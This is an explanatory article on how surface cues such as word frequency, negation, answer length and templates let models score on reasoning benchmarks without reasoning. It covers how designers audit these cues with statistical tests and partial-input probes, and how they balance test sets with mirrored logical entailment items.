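# Balancing reasoning test sets so that word frequency and co-occurrence do not give away the answer

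## How a model can score on a reasoning test by counting words

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure how well an AI model draws conclusions. Each question, or item, has a label, which is the correct answer, such as "true", "false" or the letter of an option. The score is usually the share of items the model answers correctly, and people treat a high score as evidence of reasoning. But in many benchmarks a simpler method also produces the right answers, because countable properties of the text (a word, a length, a pair of names) appear more often with one label than with another. Benchmark designers respond by balancing the test set, which means selecting, pairing, rewriting or removing items until such properties stop predicting the answer.

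Imagine a test of 200 short arguments. The model must say whether each conclusion is true or false, and the designer has written 100 items of each kind. The word "not" appears in 70% of the false items and 30% of the true ones:

| | Contains "not" | Lacks "not" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True items | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| False items | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A rule that answers "false" when an item contains "not" and "true" otherwise scores 70% on this test. It is right on the 70 false items that contain "not" and the 70 true items that lack it, or 140 out of 200. Deleting every other word from the test would not change its score.

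Coin flips would earn about 50%. That is the chance level of this test, the score to expect from guessing without information; with three equally common labels it is about 33%. The word "not" is a surface cue here, meaning a feature that anyone can count without understanding the item and that helps predict the correct answer. It works through co-occurrence with a label. (The same term covers two words or entities that appear in the same text, which matters for what a model picks up from general reading matter.)

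### Equal numbers of true and false items

The designer of this test included 100 true and 100 false items, so a model that always answers "true" gets only 50%. But the designer did not balance how often "not" appears in each kind. The rule works because 70 of the 100 items that contain "not" are false.

To stop the rule from working, the designer has to balance the word as well, for instance by rewriting items until "not" appears in 50 true and 50 false ones. The rule then gets 50 items right under each label, which is chance. A test set has single-feature balance when every feature, taken alone, is equally common under every label. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) states the condition formally for two labels as p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every i, where y is the label and x_i records whether feature i is present.

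They defend this strict standard with a case where it looks too strict. Film reviews that contain "amazing" are mostly positive, so the word is useful evidence if the goal is only to sort reviews. But a competent reader knows that "amazing" can also appear in a damning review and would not decide on that word alone, so the correlation must be removed if the aim is to test understanding. The argument is easier to make for reasoning tests, since the word "not" doesn't in itself make a conclusion false.

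Real tests have had this cue. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a model receives a claim and a reason and picks which of two candidate assumptions, called warrants, connects them. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that "not" appeared in only one of the two warrants in 64% of items, and that the warrant containing it was correct in 61% of those items. A model that chose the warrant with "not" in those items and guessed on the rest would score about 57%. The cue is weak, but "is", "do", "are" and pairs such as "will not" also gave some indication of the right answer.

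A more recent case is TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions about common misconceptions. Its two-option version pairs each of 790 questions with one true and one false answer, so the labels balance exactly. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, gave a simple classifier six features of the answer text, including negation, hedging and length, but not the questions. It reached 68.9% accuracy, which fell to 62.5% without the count of negations. They grant that a denial is often the right reply to a question about a misconception, so the cue is not purely accidental, but a model that had learned only to prefer denials would still get those questions right.

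Balancing features one at a time can leave combinations of them that predict the label. Suppose every item has a premise and a conclusion, and "not" appears in half the premises and half the conclusions under both labels, so counting it in either part alone doesn't help. If exactly one part contains "not" in every false item, and both or neither do in every true item, a model can still get a perfect score by comparing the parts. A feature that depends on two parts of an item together is a joint feature. Another example is whether the conclusion mentions a variable that the premise lacks. Niven and Kao found joint features after they had balanced the individual words in their warrants. Models trained on the balanced items still beat chance by using patterns that held across claim and warrant.

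No formal line separates using combinations of features from reasoning. Gardner and colleagues hold that the meaning of language lies in interactions between features, so removing every informative combination from a test would also remove whatever determines the right answers. Designers have to judge which combinations a model could exploit without understanding the item.

### Answering from half of the item

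Cues are often spread over many words, each too weak a signal to notice on its own. Researchers detect their combined effect with a partial-input probe, a model that receives too little of each item to solve it properly. If the probe beats chance, the part it received gives away something about the answer. Niven and Kao gave BERT, a language model from 2018, only the two warrants from each item, without the claim or the reason. Its best run scored 71%, compared with 77% for its best run on the whole item.

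The method became well known in 2018 through natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers were given a photograph's caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each of these three labels. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a successor with more varied sources, it scored about 53%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, reached 69.0% on SNLI with a different classifier and beat the most-common-label baseline on six of ten inference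 datasets.

The workers' habits explain much of this. To write a sentence that followed from the caption, they generalised, so "dog" became "animal" and a named place became "outdoors". To write one that might or might not be true, they added a purpose or a detail, which also made it longer. For contradictions they wrote "nobody" or "no", or said that the people in the picture were asleep. "Cat" marked contradiction too, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. These sentences are labelled correctly but, as Gururangan and colleagues point out, the sample contains too many contradictions of one kind and too few of another. They suggested balancing such patterns across labels rather than trying to remove them.

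They also split the SNLI test set by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had succeeded. The best full model they tried, which also received the premise, scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. This gap is consistent with full models using the same cues, though the second group may be harder for other reasons as well. A probe like this classifier shows that a cue is available, but it takes further evidence to show that another model relies on it.

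### Two sources of cues

Some cues are patterns within the benchmark, which a model can learn from similar data. Others are associations learned in pretraining, when a language model is trained on a huge body of general text, and the model can use these on a test it has never seen. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the first kind statistical shortcuts and the second knowledge-based shortcuts, and separates them in experiments on visual benchmarks.

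Researchers withheld the images and videos and scored a small language model on the text of the questions alone, before and after training it on other questions from the same test. VSI-Bench contains spatial questions about videos, written from templates, and the answer to more than half of its counting questions is "2". Training raised the model's score on VSI-Bench from 24.7 to 42.7. On MMMU, which relies heavily on academic knowledge, the score barely changed (34.2 before, 33.6 after). Yet GPT-4o, a much larger model, answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without any images. Its success must have come mostly from knowledge it already had.

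Associations learned in pretraining can also affect results on tests of pure inference. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, asked three large models whether a hypothesis followed from a premise and, separately, whether the hypothesis was true. The models were about twice as likely to wrongly say that a hypothesis followed when they rated it as true. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not imply "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but if the second statement appeared often enough in pretraining, a model may say it follows from any premise.

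Models can also use pretraining frequency as a cue, which is how often a word or phrase appears in the text a model learned from. "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" implies "Whiskey contains alcohol", but the reverse does not hold. "Contains" is also the more common expression, so a rule that accepts only inferences from rarer to more common wording gets both directions right. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, sorted inference items by whether they fit this rule. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model rates a random positive example above a random negative one, on a scale where 50 is chance. Four models of up to 70 billion parameters scored 8 to 14 points lower on the items that broke the rule than on those that fit it.

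They then fine-tuned the models on inference data with the same skew, and the two sources of cues reinforced each other. LLaMA-3-8B's score rose from 74.0 to 85.2 on items that fit the rule, but only from 61.7 to 62.5 on items that broke it. The cue partly reflects how language works. General words tend to be more common than specific ones, and inferences from specific to general are often valid. For example, if someone whispers, they also talk. Removing the cue from a test therefore also removes some of the natural pattern of language.

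### Models that never trained on the benchmark

Regularities inside a benchmark can distort scores even for general models, which mostly take such tests without being fine-tuned on them, because the same regularities also occur outside the benchmark.

Word patterns that give away the answer can enter a test through the templates used to generate its questions. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions made with VSI-Bench's own templates but from different scenes, so the model saw no test items. Its score rose by 18.8 points without the video and by 20.4 points with it. A developer who tested the model only with the video would have reported a large improvement in spatial understanding.

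Writing habits can also give away the answer. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave several language models the instructions that SNLI's crowd workers had received. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the human sentences scored 72% on held-out human sentences and 88% on GPT-4's. GPT-4 showed the human habits more strongly, using the generic "person" in sentences that follow from the premise and "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. A classifier trained on GPT-4's sentences transferred less well, scoring 65% on the human ones, which is still far above the one-third expected by chance.

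General-purpose models are also trained on plenty of this material. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues rewrote 62 existing language datasets, including inference datasets, as instructions for training a model they called FLAN. Such collections are now common in training data. A FLAN collection supplied 5 billion of the 100 billion tokens (word fragments) in a late stage of training for the open model Olmo 3, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). The developers screened that mixture for overlap with evaluation data, but such screening targets copies of test items, not word patterns such as the frequent use of "nobody" in contradictions.

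Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, estimated how much exposure to test-like material raises scores. Among 56 models without a declared fine-tuning stage, those from after November 2023 beat older ones by 19 points on school mathematics problems when compared at equal compute. After all the models were trained on the same task material, the gap shrank to half a point. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unused half. A related detective benchmark showed no gain, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because Olmo 3 was near chance on it before the training. Both results reflect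 everything that a benchmark's items have in common, including format and plot, so they do not isolate the effect of word cues.

Direct evidence that general models use word cues is more tentative. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained simple classifiers on the words, word pairs and readability statistics of 19 benchmarks. On several benchmarks, the classifiers predicted the answers well above chance. Some language models did better on the items these classifiers got right, but others showed no such difference, and Pacchiardi and colleagues call the finding inconclusive.

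### Balancing what a model learns from and balancing what tests it

Balancing a training set changes what a model learns. If "not" is equally common under both labels in that set, relying on the word alone doesn't help the model during training. Balancing a test set changes what the model's score means, but not the model itself.

For their main result, Niven and Kao left the cues in BERT's training data but tested it on items in which each warrant was right once and wrong once, so the cues no longer predicted the answer. BERT's best score dropped from 77% to 53%.

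Namjoo and colleagues note that removing a bias during training does not remove the cue from the evaluation set, where every other model can still use it. The designer of a public benchmark controls only the test items, not the data those models were trained on.

The difference matters even for a capable model. Suppose a model solves 60% of the items in the invented test by reasoning and uses the "not" rule for the other 40%, where the rule is also right 70% of the time. It scores 60 + 0.7 × 40 = 88%. A second model solves the same 60% and flips a coin for the rest, so it scores 80%. The two reason equally well, but the first scores eight points higher on the skewed test. If "not" were spread evenly over the labels, both would score 80%.

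## Measuring the cues before changing anything

The designer of the invented test could see that "not" was the cue. In a real test, a cue might be any of several thousand words, an answer's length, or a combination of features, so designers audit the items before changing them. The simplest audits count single words. Others train a small classifier on a few features, or a language model on part of each item, to detect cues that counting single words would miss.

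### Testing one word at a time

Gardner and colleagues call a task with single-feature balance a competency problem. A finite test set will deviate from p(y | x_i) = 0.5 by chance even when its writers have no bias. If a word appears in ten items, six of them may well be true. Gardner and colleagues start from a simple model of biased writing to decide how large a deviation must be before it counts as a cue.

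A writer draws items from an imaginary pool in which the feature is equally common under both labels. Whenever an item combines the feature with label 0, the writer rejects it with probability r and draws another. Items that combine the feature with label 1 always stay. Suppose the writer draws 200 items with the feature, 100 under each label. All 100 with label 1 survive, along with 100(1 − r) of the others, so the share of label 1 among the survivors is

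p(y = 1 | x_i = 1) = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

This is 0.5 when r is 0 and approaches 1 as r approaches 1. In the invented test, 70% of the items with "not" were false, which corresponds to r = 4/7, as if the designer had thrown away four of every seven true items that contained "not". Gardner and colleagues claim only that the model roughly reproduces the outcome of many kinds of bias, not that people actually write this way. In SNLI, "nobody" appears almost only in contradictions, so its r is close to 1.

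The next step is to test whether r is zero. Let n be the number of items that contain the feature, p̂ the share of them that have the label in question, and p0 the share to expect without bias (0.5 for two equally common labels, 1/3 for three). Then

z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n)

The denominator is the standard deviation of p̂ when there is no bias, so z measures how large the deviation is relative to typical chance variation. If a word appears in 400 items and 57.5% of them have the same label, the denominator is 0.025 and z = 0.075/0.025 = 3. If it appears in 1,600 items with the same percentage, the denominator halves and z = 6.

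Whether a z of 3 is alarming depends on how many words the auditor tests. SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, so at a significance level of 1%, about 280 of them would look suspicious by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore apply the standard Bonferroni correction, dividing the significance level by the number of words. This raises the threshold for z from about 2.3 to about 5, which still flags the word with 1,600 occurrences but no longer flags the one with 400.

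Both words have the same bias, with r at about 0.26. Collecting more items from the same writers reduces the scatter around the expected share of 57.5% but doesn't move the share itself. The variance of p̂ is p(1 − p)/n, or (1 − r)/((2 − r)²n). (The paper prints this with the fraction squared, apparently by mistake.) The standard deviation is therefore about 2.5 percentage points at 400 occurrences and 1.2 at 1,600. A larger dataset makes the writers' habit easier to detect, and easier for a model to learn. Hiring more writers helps only where their habits differ, but they all read the same instructions and share a language in which some words are more common.

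The same arithmetic makes the z-test weak on small benchmarks. In the invented test set, "not" appears in 100 items, 70 of them false, which gives z = 4. A designer who suspected "not" from the start would flag it, but one who screened 1,000 words would need a z of about 4.3 and would miss it, even though answering "false" whenever "not" appears is right 70% of the time. Gardner and colleagues saw this effect in SNLI, where a random 24% of the training data had far fewer flagged words than the full set. The same writers produced both, so the smaller sample was no less biased. A test set of a few hundred items can therefore pass this audit and still contain a serious cue.

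An older way to rank cues is pointwise mutual information, log(p̂(y | x_i)/p̂(y)), which Gururangan and colleagues used on SNLI. It compares a label's share among the items containing a word to its share overall, and ignores how often the word occurs. With two equally common labels, a word whose items have one label 57.5% of the time scores about 0.2 bits for that label, whether it appears 40 times or 4,000 times. A word that appears once scores a full bit, the maximum, for the label of its only item. Analysts who use this measure therefore have to set a minimum count by hand.

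The z-test instead brings out common words with a mild skew. In SNLI, the words most strongly tied to the "neither" label were "for" and "to", probably because crowd workers often added a purpose when writing hypotheses for that label. "There" and "near" were associated with hypotheses that follow from the premise. Models do learn these milder associations. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to a language model fine-tuned on SNLI. The model gave each label 8 to 15 points more probability for the 50 words with that label's highest z-scores than for the 50 with its lowest. One-word inputs are unnatural, as the researchers acknowledge, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a word affects the model's prediction in a full sentence.

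A person still has to review what the test flags. Gardner and colleagues also applied it to a grammar task, which asks whether a phrase belongs to the verb ("ate spaghetti with forks") or to the noun ("ate spaghetti with meatballs"). Some verb-preposition pairs predicted the answer almost perfectly. "Have" with "of" did so because "of" hardly ever attaches to "have" in English grammar, and no rewriting of the dataset could or should balance that.

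### How often a cue applies and how often it is right

A high z means that a skew is unlikely to be an accident, but it doesn't tell the designer how many points a model could gain from it. Niven and Kao measure this for tests that offer a choice between two texts, using these quantities:

- The applicability of a cue is the number of items in which it appears in one option but not the other.
- Its productivity is the share of those items in which the option that contains it is correct.
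- Its coverage is its applicability divided by the total number of items.

A cue is worth following if its productivity exceeds 1/m, where m is the number of options. A model that follows it wherever it applies and guesses elsewhere has an expected accuracy of 1/m + coverage × (productivity − 1/m). For "not" in the argument task, the figures differ a good deal between the parts of the dataset:

| Part of the dataset | Productivity | Coverage | Expected accuracy of the "not" rule |
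|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 65% | 66% | 59.9% |
| Validation | 62% | 44% | 55.3% |
| Test | 52% | 77% | 51.5% |

The rule based on "not" is almost useless on the test items, yet BERT scored up to 71% on them from the warrants alone, so "not" can explain very little of that score. Niven and Kao also found that, on the items that were easy for it, BERT relied on "not" less than two simpler models did. An audit that checked only the strongest single word would have missed most of the problem.

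A cue can also have high productivity but low coverage, or the reverse. Ullrich, Drchal and colleagues (2022) computed both for Czech fact-checking data, in which each claim is supported, refuted or undecided. In a Czech translation of FEVER, a large English dataset of this kind, the word "není" ("is not") had a productivity of 0.91 for refuted claims but a coverage of only 0.02. They ranked cues by the harmonic mean of the two numbers, which put "je" ("is") first, with a productivity of 0.34 and a coverage of 0.24. But with three labels, 0.34 is barely better than guessing. By the formula above, "je" would add about 0.2 points to a guesser's score and "není" about 1.2, so "není" should rank higher, although neither would matter much alone.

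### Small classifiers that combine features

Namjoo and colleagues audited TruthfulQA using six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, its number of negation words, the share of its words that are hedges such as "probably", its length in words, its average word length, and the share of its words that are distinct. A logistic regression, which weights each feature and adds up the results, then predicts whether the answer is true. None of the features describes the subject of the answer.

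They used cross-validation because a classifier can look good on data it has already seen. They split the 790 questions into five groups, or folds, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every fold had been the test set. They always put both answers to a question in the same fold. The two answers share a topic and often some wording but have opposite labels, so a classifier trained on one could learn something about the other.

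The classifier reached an accuracy of 68.9% and an AUC of 0.715 (chance is 0.5). To estimate the AUC expected by chance in this audit, Namjoo and colleagues repeated it 10,000 times, randomly swapping the labels within pairs each time. The AUC in these runs averaged 0.497 with a standard deviation of 0.017, so the real result is about 13 standard deviations above that average.

A classifier this simple is also easy to inspect. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, a z of about 9 by the single-word test, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Removing the classifier's two negation features lowers its AUC to 0.592, so most of the signal comes from negation, but some remains in length and style.

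The same six features gave very different results on other datasets:

| Dataset | Text the classifier saw | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Correct and invented answers | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Correct and invented medical answers | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA | True and false answers | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Hypotheses without premises | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Hypotheses without premises | 0.591 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions without the passage | 0.525 |
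| PIQA | Solutions to practical problems | 0.509 |
| RTE | Hypotheses without premises | 0.500 |

In HaluEval QA, a test of whether models can recognise invented answers, the invented answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. Without the length-related features, the classifier's AUC drops to 0.544. The flaw also affects HaluBench, a later benchmark that took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA. The classifier reached an AUC of 0.971 on those examples.

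The low scores in the table need more careful interpretation. With 3,676 texts, PIQA's 0.509 is statistically distinguishable from chance, but the difference is too small to matter. RTE's score is exactly at chance, but it comes from only 277 texts, and its 95% confidence interval of 0.435 to 0.571 allows for a larger cue than PIQA's or BoolQ's. SNLI's 0.591 looks mild only because none of the six features records words such as "sleeping". The hypothesis-only classifiers that got about two thirds of SNLI's labels right could use such words.

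Namjoo and colleagues prefer AUC to accuracy for comparisons across datasets. On OpenBookQA, where each question has one right option and three wrong ones, the classifier's accuracy was 75%, the same as it would get by calling every option wrong. Its AUC was 0.542, which shows that the features contributed little.

A fixed list of features can only find the cues its designers thought of. Pacchiardi and colleagues avoided this limit by giving logistic regressions the words and adjacent word pairs of the whole prompt. They tried thirteen feature sets on each of their 19 benchmarks, chose the best on one portion of the data and reported its result on another, so that a lucky choice among the thirteen would not inflate the score. Since the benchmarks have different numbers of labels, they used Cohen's kappa:

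κ = (observed accuracy − chance accuracy) / (1 − chance accuracy)

Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The "not" rule, which is 70% accurate on two balanced labels, has a kappa of 0.4. Nine of the 19 benchmarks had a kappa above 0.2, the level that Pacchiardi and colleagues treat as small but detectable. Corporate Lobbying, a legal benchmark, and SpaceNLI, which tests spatial inference, exceeded 0.6, equivalent to 80% accuracy on a balanced two-way choice.

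Large language models did not score noticeably higher on the predictable benchmarks than on the others, which suggests that the predictable ones are not just easier. However, the classifier takes the whole prompt as input, so some of the words it uses may be legitimate evidence about the answer. An audit restricted to the answer options or the hypothesis is easier to interpret.

### Training a language model on the test set

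A language model can pick up patterns that nobody has turned into a feature. For their Test-set Stress-Test, Brown and colleagues fine-tune one on the text of the questions and options, without the images or videos, using the same five-fold cross-validation.

They train on the test set itself because most benchmarks of this kind have no training set, and a separate one could miss quirks specific to the test questions. The procedure takes about 36 minutes on one high-end chip for VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions.

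The resulting score still mixes the two sources of cues, since the model brings knowledge from pretraining. To separate them, Brown and colleagues subtract the zero-shot score, which is what the same model achieves on the same text before any training on the benchmark. The difference estimates how much it learned from regularities in the test set. With Qwen2-7B, a fairly small open model, they obtained these results:

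| Benchmark | Zero-shot | After training on the other folds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The differences come from unrounded scores.) Templates generated most of the questions in VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, and the cues are easy to find. Many counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2". In the CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera, books are closer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, while a bookcase is closer in none of 42. The single-word test would have caught both, with z = 7 for books.

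MMStar serves as a control because its questions were selected to require the image. Before training, the model scored close to chance on both MMStar (24.2) and VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5). Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. Testing without images only before training would have made the two benchmarks look equally sound.

Brown and colleagues also run a faster version that uses a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on hand-designed features, which shows more directly where the signal comes from. For questions about an object's size, nearly all of the signal came from the average size of that type of object in the training folds. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench average 90 cm with a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, so a model can answer without seeing the one in the video.

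If a feature like this average is computed for a held-out question using that question's own answer, the label leaks into the feature and the audit shows a cue that isn't there. To check for this, Brown and colleagues recommend shuffling the answers in the held-out fold and confirming that no feature value changes.

The way the designer forms the folds also affects the measured score. Several questions in VSI-Bench concern the same room, and random folds put some of them in training and others in the test. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about a room in the same fold, the random forest's score fell from 43.0 to 38.8. The language model's gain fell only from 17.9 to 17.0 points, so most of what it learned was not specific to a room.

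Small differences in the table mean little. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its reply with a word instead of an option letter, and the scoring gave these replies the credit expected from a random guess. Counting them as wrong would raise the gain from 13.1 to about 18.4 points, but part of that would come from learning the answer format. The CV-Bench gain also varied between about 13 and 18 points across reruns. On MMMU, the change is −0.7 when scored by the probability of the correct option and +5.4 when scored by accuracy. The gains on MMStar and VideoMME are therefore hard to distinguish from zero. The VSI-Bench gain is much larger than these effects and varied little between reruns.

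Variation between runs also weakens Niven and Kao's well-known explanation of BERT's best score of 77% on the argument task. They attribute 71 points to the warrants alone, four more to adding the reason and two more to adding the claim, but all of these figures come from the best of 20 runs. In the median run, BERT scored 67.5% with the warrants alone and only 57.4% with the warrants and the reason, so this breakdown does not hold for a typical run. The warrants clearly contain strong cues, but it is less certain that cues explain all of the score.

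### What a probe's score does not settle

Models that see a whole item may use all of it even when a partial-input probe scores well. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports experiments with edited contexts, using items that a probe without the context was bound to get wrong. Models that saw the whole item got most of them right, so they were using the context even though the cues were available in their training data.

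The probe may also succeed by legitimate means. Suppose a multiple-choice question offers a styrofoam plate, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only the options might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer that question. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two cases. Three large models answer from the options alone and guess the missing question, and another model judges whether the guess matches the real one. An item counts as having a shortcut only if the models choose the right answer but guess the wrong question.

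The best judge agreed with human annotators on 82% of a sample of 271 items, compared with 64% for a baseline that labels every item sound. The method depends on models accurately reporting the question they inferred, which they may not do. But it addresses a weakness of audits that withhold the question, since strong models are good at guessing it.

Designers are more likely to be misled by a probe that fails. It is tempting to read a score at chance as a certificate that the test is clean, and Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset to show why it isn't one. They added a code word to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis, chosen so that the two together determine the label:

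| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Follows | Neither | Contradicts |
| Premise has C | Contradicts | Follows | Neither |
| Premise has E | Neither | Contradicts | Follows |

Every row and every column contains each label once. A probe given only the premise or only the hypothesis therefore learns nothing from the code word, because each code word goes with all three labels equally often. The single-word test does not flag the code words either, since each has a share of exactly one third under every label. Even a logistic regression on the separate words of the whole item would fail, because it adds up the contributions of single words and each code word contributes zero. A model given both parts can memorise the nine combinations and score 100% without understanding a sentence. The code words form a joint feature. Of the audits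 above, only training a flexible model on the full item would catch it, and that model might equally have learned the real task.

Real datasets contain weaker versions of this. Feng and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI's hypotheses alone and got 70.1% of the test items right. When they added one word, the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%. The gain of 4.5 points equals 15% of the items that the hypothesis-only model had failed, which researchers had been treating as the hard ones.

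In one of these items, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the extra word is "camera". The model correctly answered that the hypothesis contradicts the premise. In the most similar training items, the premises ending in "camera" mostly described children smiling at a camera, and the hypotheses about crying contradicted them. Feng and colleagues count "camera" as a cue because a person shown only that word would not see a contradiction, though one could argue that the word is weak but legitimate evidence about a child's mood.

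Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a text-only audit of a visual benchmark cannot detect cues that involve the image, and that a stronger model might learn more from the text than theirs did. A small gain such as MMMU's is therefore only a lower bound on how much shortcuts can help. Designers can find more shortcuts by withholding each part of an item in turn and then restoring a word or two. However, Feng and colleagues point out that designers cannot test for every possible shortcut, because anyone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a set of rules that solves the task.

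## Building mirrored items in which every sentence appears with both labels

A designer can remove many cues without finding them first by putting each sentence in one item whose answer is "true" and another whose answer is "false". Nothing about the sentence alone can then predict the label. Groups of items with this property are called mirrored items. They are easiest to build in formal logic, where a program can check every label.

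*Can Neural Networks Understand Logical Entailment?* (Evans, Saxton and colleagues, 2018) tested whether neural networks can tell if one logical formula entails another. The formulas combine true-or-false variables, such as p and q, with "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if ... then" (→). A premise A entails a conclusion B, written A ⊨ B, if every assignment of truth values that makes A true also makes B true.

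### Cues in randomly sampled formulas

Evans and colleagues generated 50,000 items in the obvious way, by alternating between sampling a pair in which A entails B and a pair in which it doesn't. This gave equal numbers of true and false items, but the two kinds differed in many features that can be counted. In the table, "top connective" means the one that joins a formula's largest parts, such as the ∧ in (p ∨ q) ∧ r. The last three rows are averages.

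| | True items | False items |
|---|---|---|
| Premise has "and" as top connective | 35% | 20% |
| Conclusion has "and" as top connective | 13% | 33% |
| Conclusion has "not" as top connective | 18% | 30% |
| Conclusion has "or" as top connective | 34% | 16% |
| Assignments that make the premise true | 3.7 | 10.3 |
| Assignments that make the conclusion true | 22.1 | 11.7 |
| Variables in the conclusion but not the premise | 0.80 | 1.39 |

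These differences follow from the definition of entailment, not from crowd workers' habits. The premise p ∧ q ∧ r is true under only one of the eight assignments to its variables, so it entails any conclusion that is true under that assignment. The premise p ∨ q ∨ r is true under seven of the eight, and a conclusion must be true under all seven to be entailed. Random premises that entail something therefore tend to be true under few assignments, and the conclusions they entail tend to be true under many.

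A model could exploit this without reading the premise by answering "false" whenever the conclusion's top connective was "and" or "not", and "true" otherwise. It would be right on 69% of the true items and 63% of the false ones, or 66% overall. Comparing lengths would have revealed almost nothing of the problem, since the average conclusion had 8.33 symbols in true items and 8.28 in false ones.

### Four formulas, four items

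Evans and colleagues instead looked for two premises and two conclusions that satisfy four conditions:

A1 ⊨ B1  A2 ⊨ B2  A1 ⊭ B2  A2 ⊭ B1

Each group yields two true items and two false ones, and each of the four formulas appears once under each label. The groups were built from a large collection of pairs in which A entails B. The program minisat checked each pair by searching for an assignment that makes A ∧ ¬B true. If there is none, A entails B. Each group combines two of these pairs, chosen so that neither premise entails the other pair's conclusion.

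In the paper's own example, A1 is p, B1 is p ∨ q, A2 is ¬p ∧ ¬q and B2 is ¬q:

| Premise | Conclusion | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | p ∨ q | True | Whenever p is true, "p or q" is true |
| ¬p ∧ ¬q | ¬q | True | The conclusion is half of the premise |
| p | ¬q | False | If p and q are both true, the premise holds and the conclusion fails |
| ¬p ∧ ¬q | p ∨ q | False | If p and q are both false, the premise holds and the conclusion fails |

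Under these conditions, a premise cannot be a contradiction, because a contradiction entails everything, and a conclusion cannot be true under all assignments. One premise in a group also cannot entail the other. If A1 entailed A2, it would also entail B2, which would violate the third condition.

The formulas that survive the search are therefore not a typical sample. "And" is the top connective in 49% of the premises and only 10% of the conclusions. This difference doesn't help a model guess the label, because both percentages are the same for true and false items. All the other counts that Evans and colleagues took from single formulas also match across the two labels. For example, an average of 3.86 assignments make the premise true in both true and false items.

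The labels stay balanced only if each group of items is kept whole. Evans and colleagues removed validation and test formulas that matched a training formula apart from the names of the variables. A designer who deletes one item for such a reason has to delete the rest of its group as well, or some formulas will be left with a single label. Splitting a group between training and test data is worse, because a model that had memorised a formula with the label "true" could infer that its remaining appearance must be "false".

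### What the construction guarantees

A model that receives only the premise has the same input for A1 with B1 as for A1 with B2, so it gives both items the same answer. One item is true and the other false, so the model gets exactly one right. The same happens with A2, so it gets two of the four items right. If it answers at random, it gets two right on average. The same reasoning applies to a model that receives only the conclusion. It holds for any model, however capable, and for any feature of a single formula.

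Evans and colleagues used such one-sided models to check their generator. A score clearly above 50% would have meant that something had gone wrong.

A weaker guarantee covers models that receive both formulas but judge them separately. Suppose a model gives the premise a score a(A) and the conclusion a score b(B), adds them, and answers "true" if the sum exceeds a threshold t. Its total scores for the two kinds of item are

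True items: [a(A1) + b(B1)] + [a(A2) + b(B2)]

False items: [a(A1) + b(B2)] + [a(A2) + b(B1)]

Both lines contain the same four terms, so their totals are equal. To get all four items right, the model would have to score both true items above t and both false items at or below t. The true items would then total more than 2t and the false items at most 2t, which is impossible because the totals are equal.

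An additive model can still label three of the four items correctly. Let a(A1) = 2, b(B1) = 1, and the other two scores be 0. The true items then score 3 and 0, and the false items score 2 and 1. With a threshold of 2.5, the model mislabels only A2 with B2. It could in principle reach 75% on a mirrored test, although it would need scores that worked across thousands of groups.

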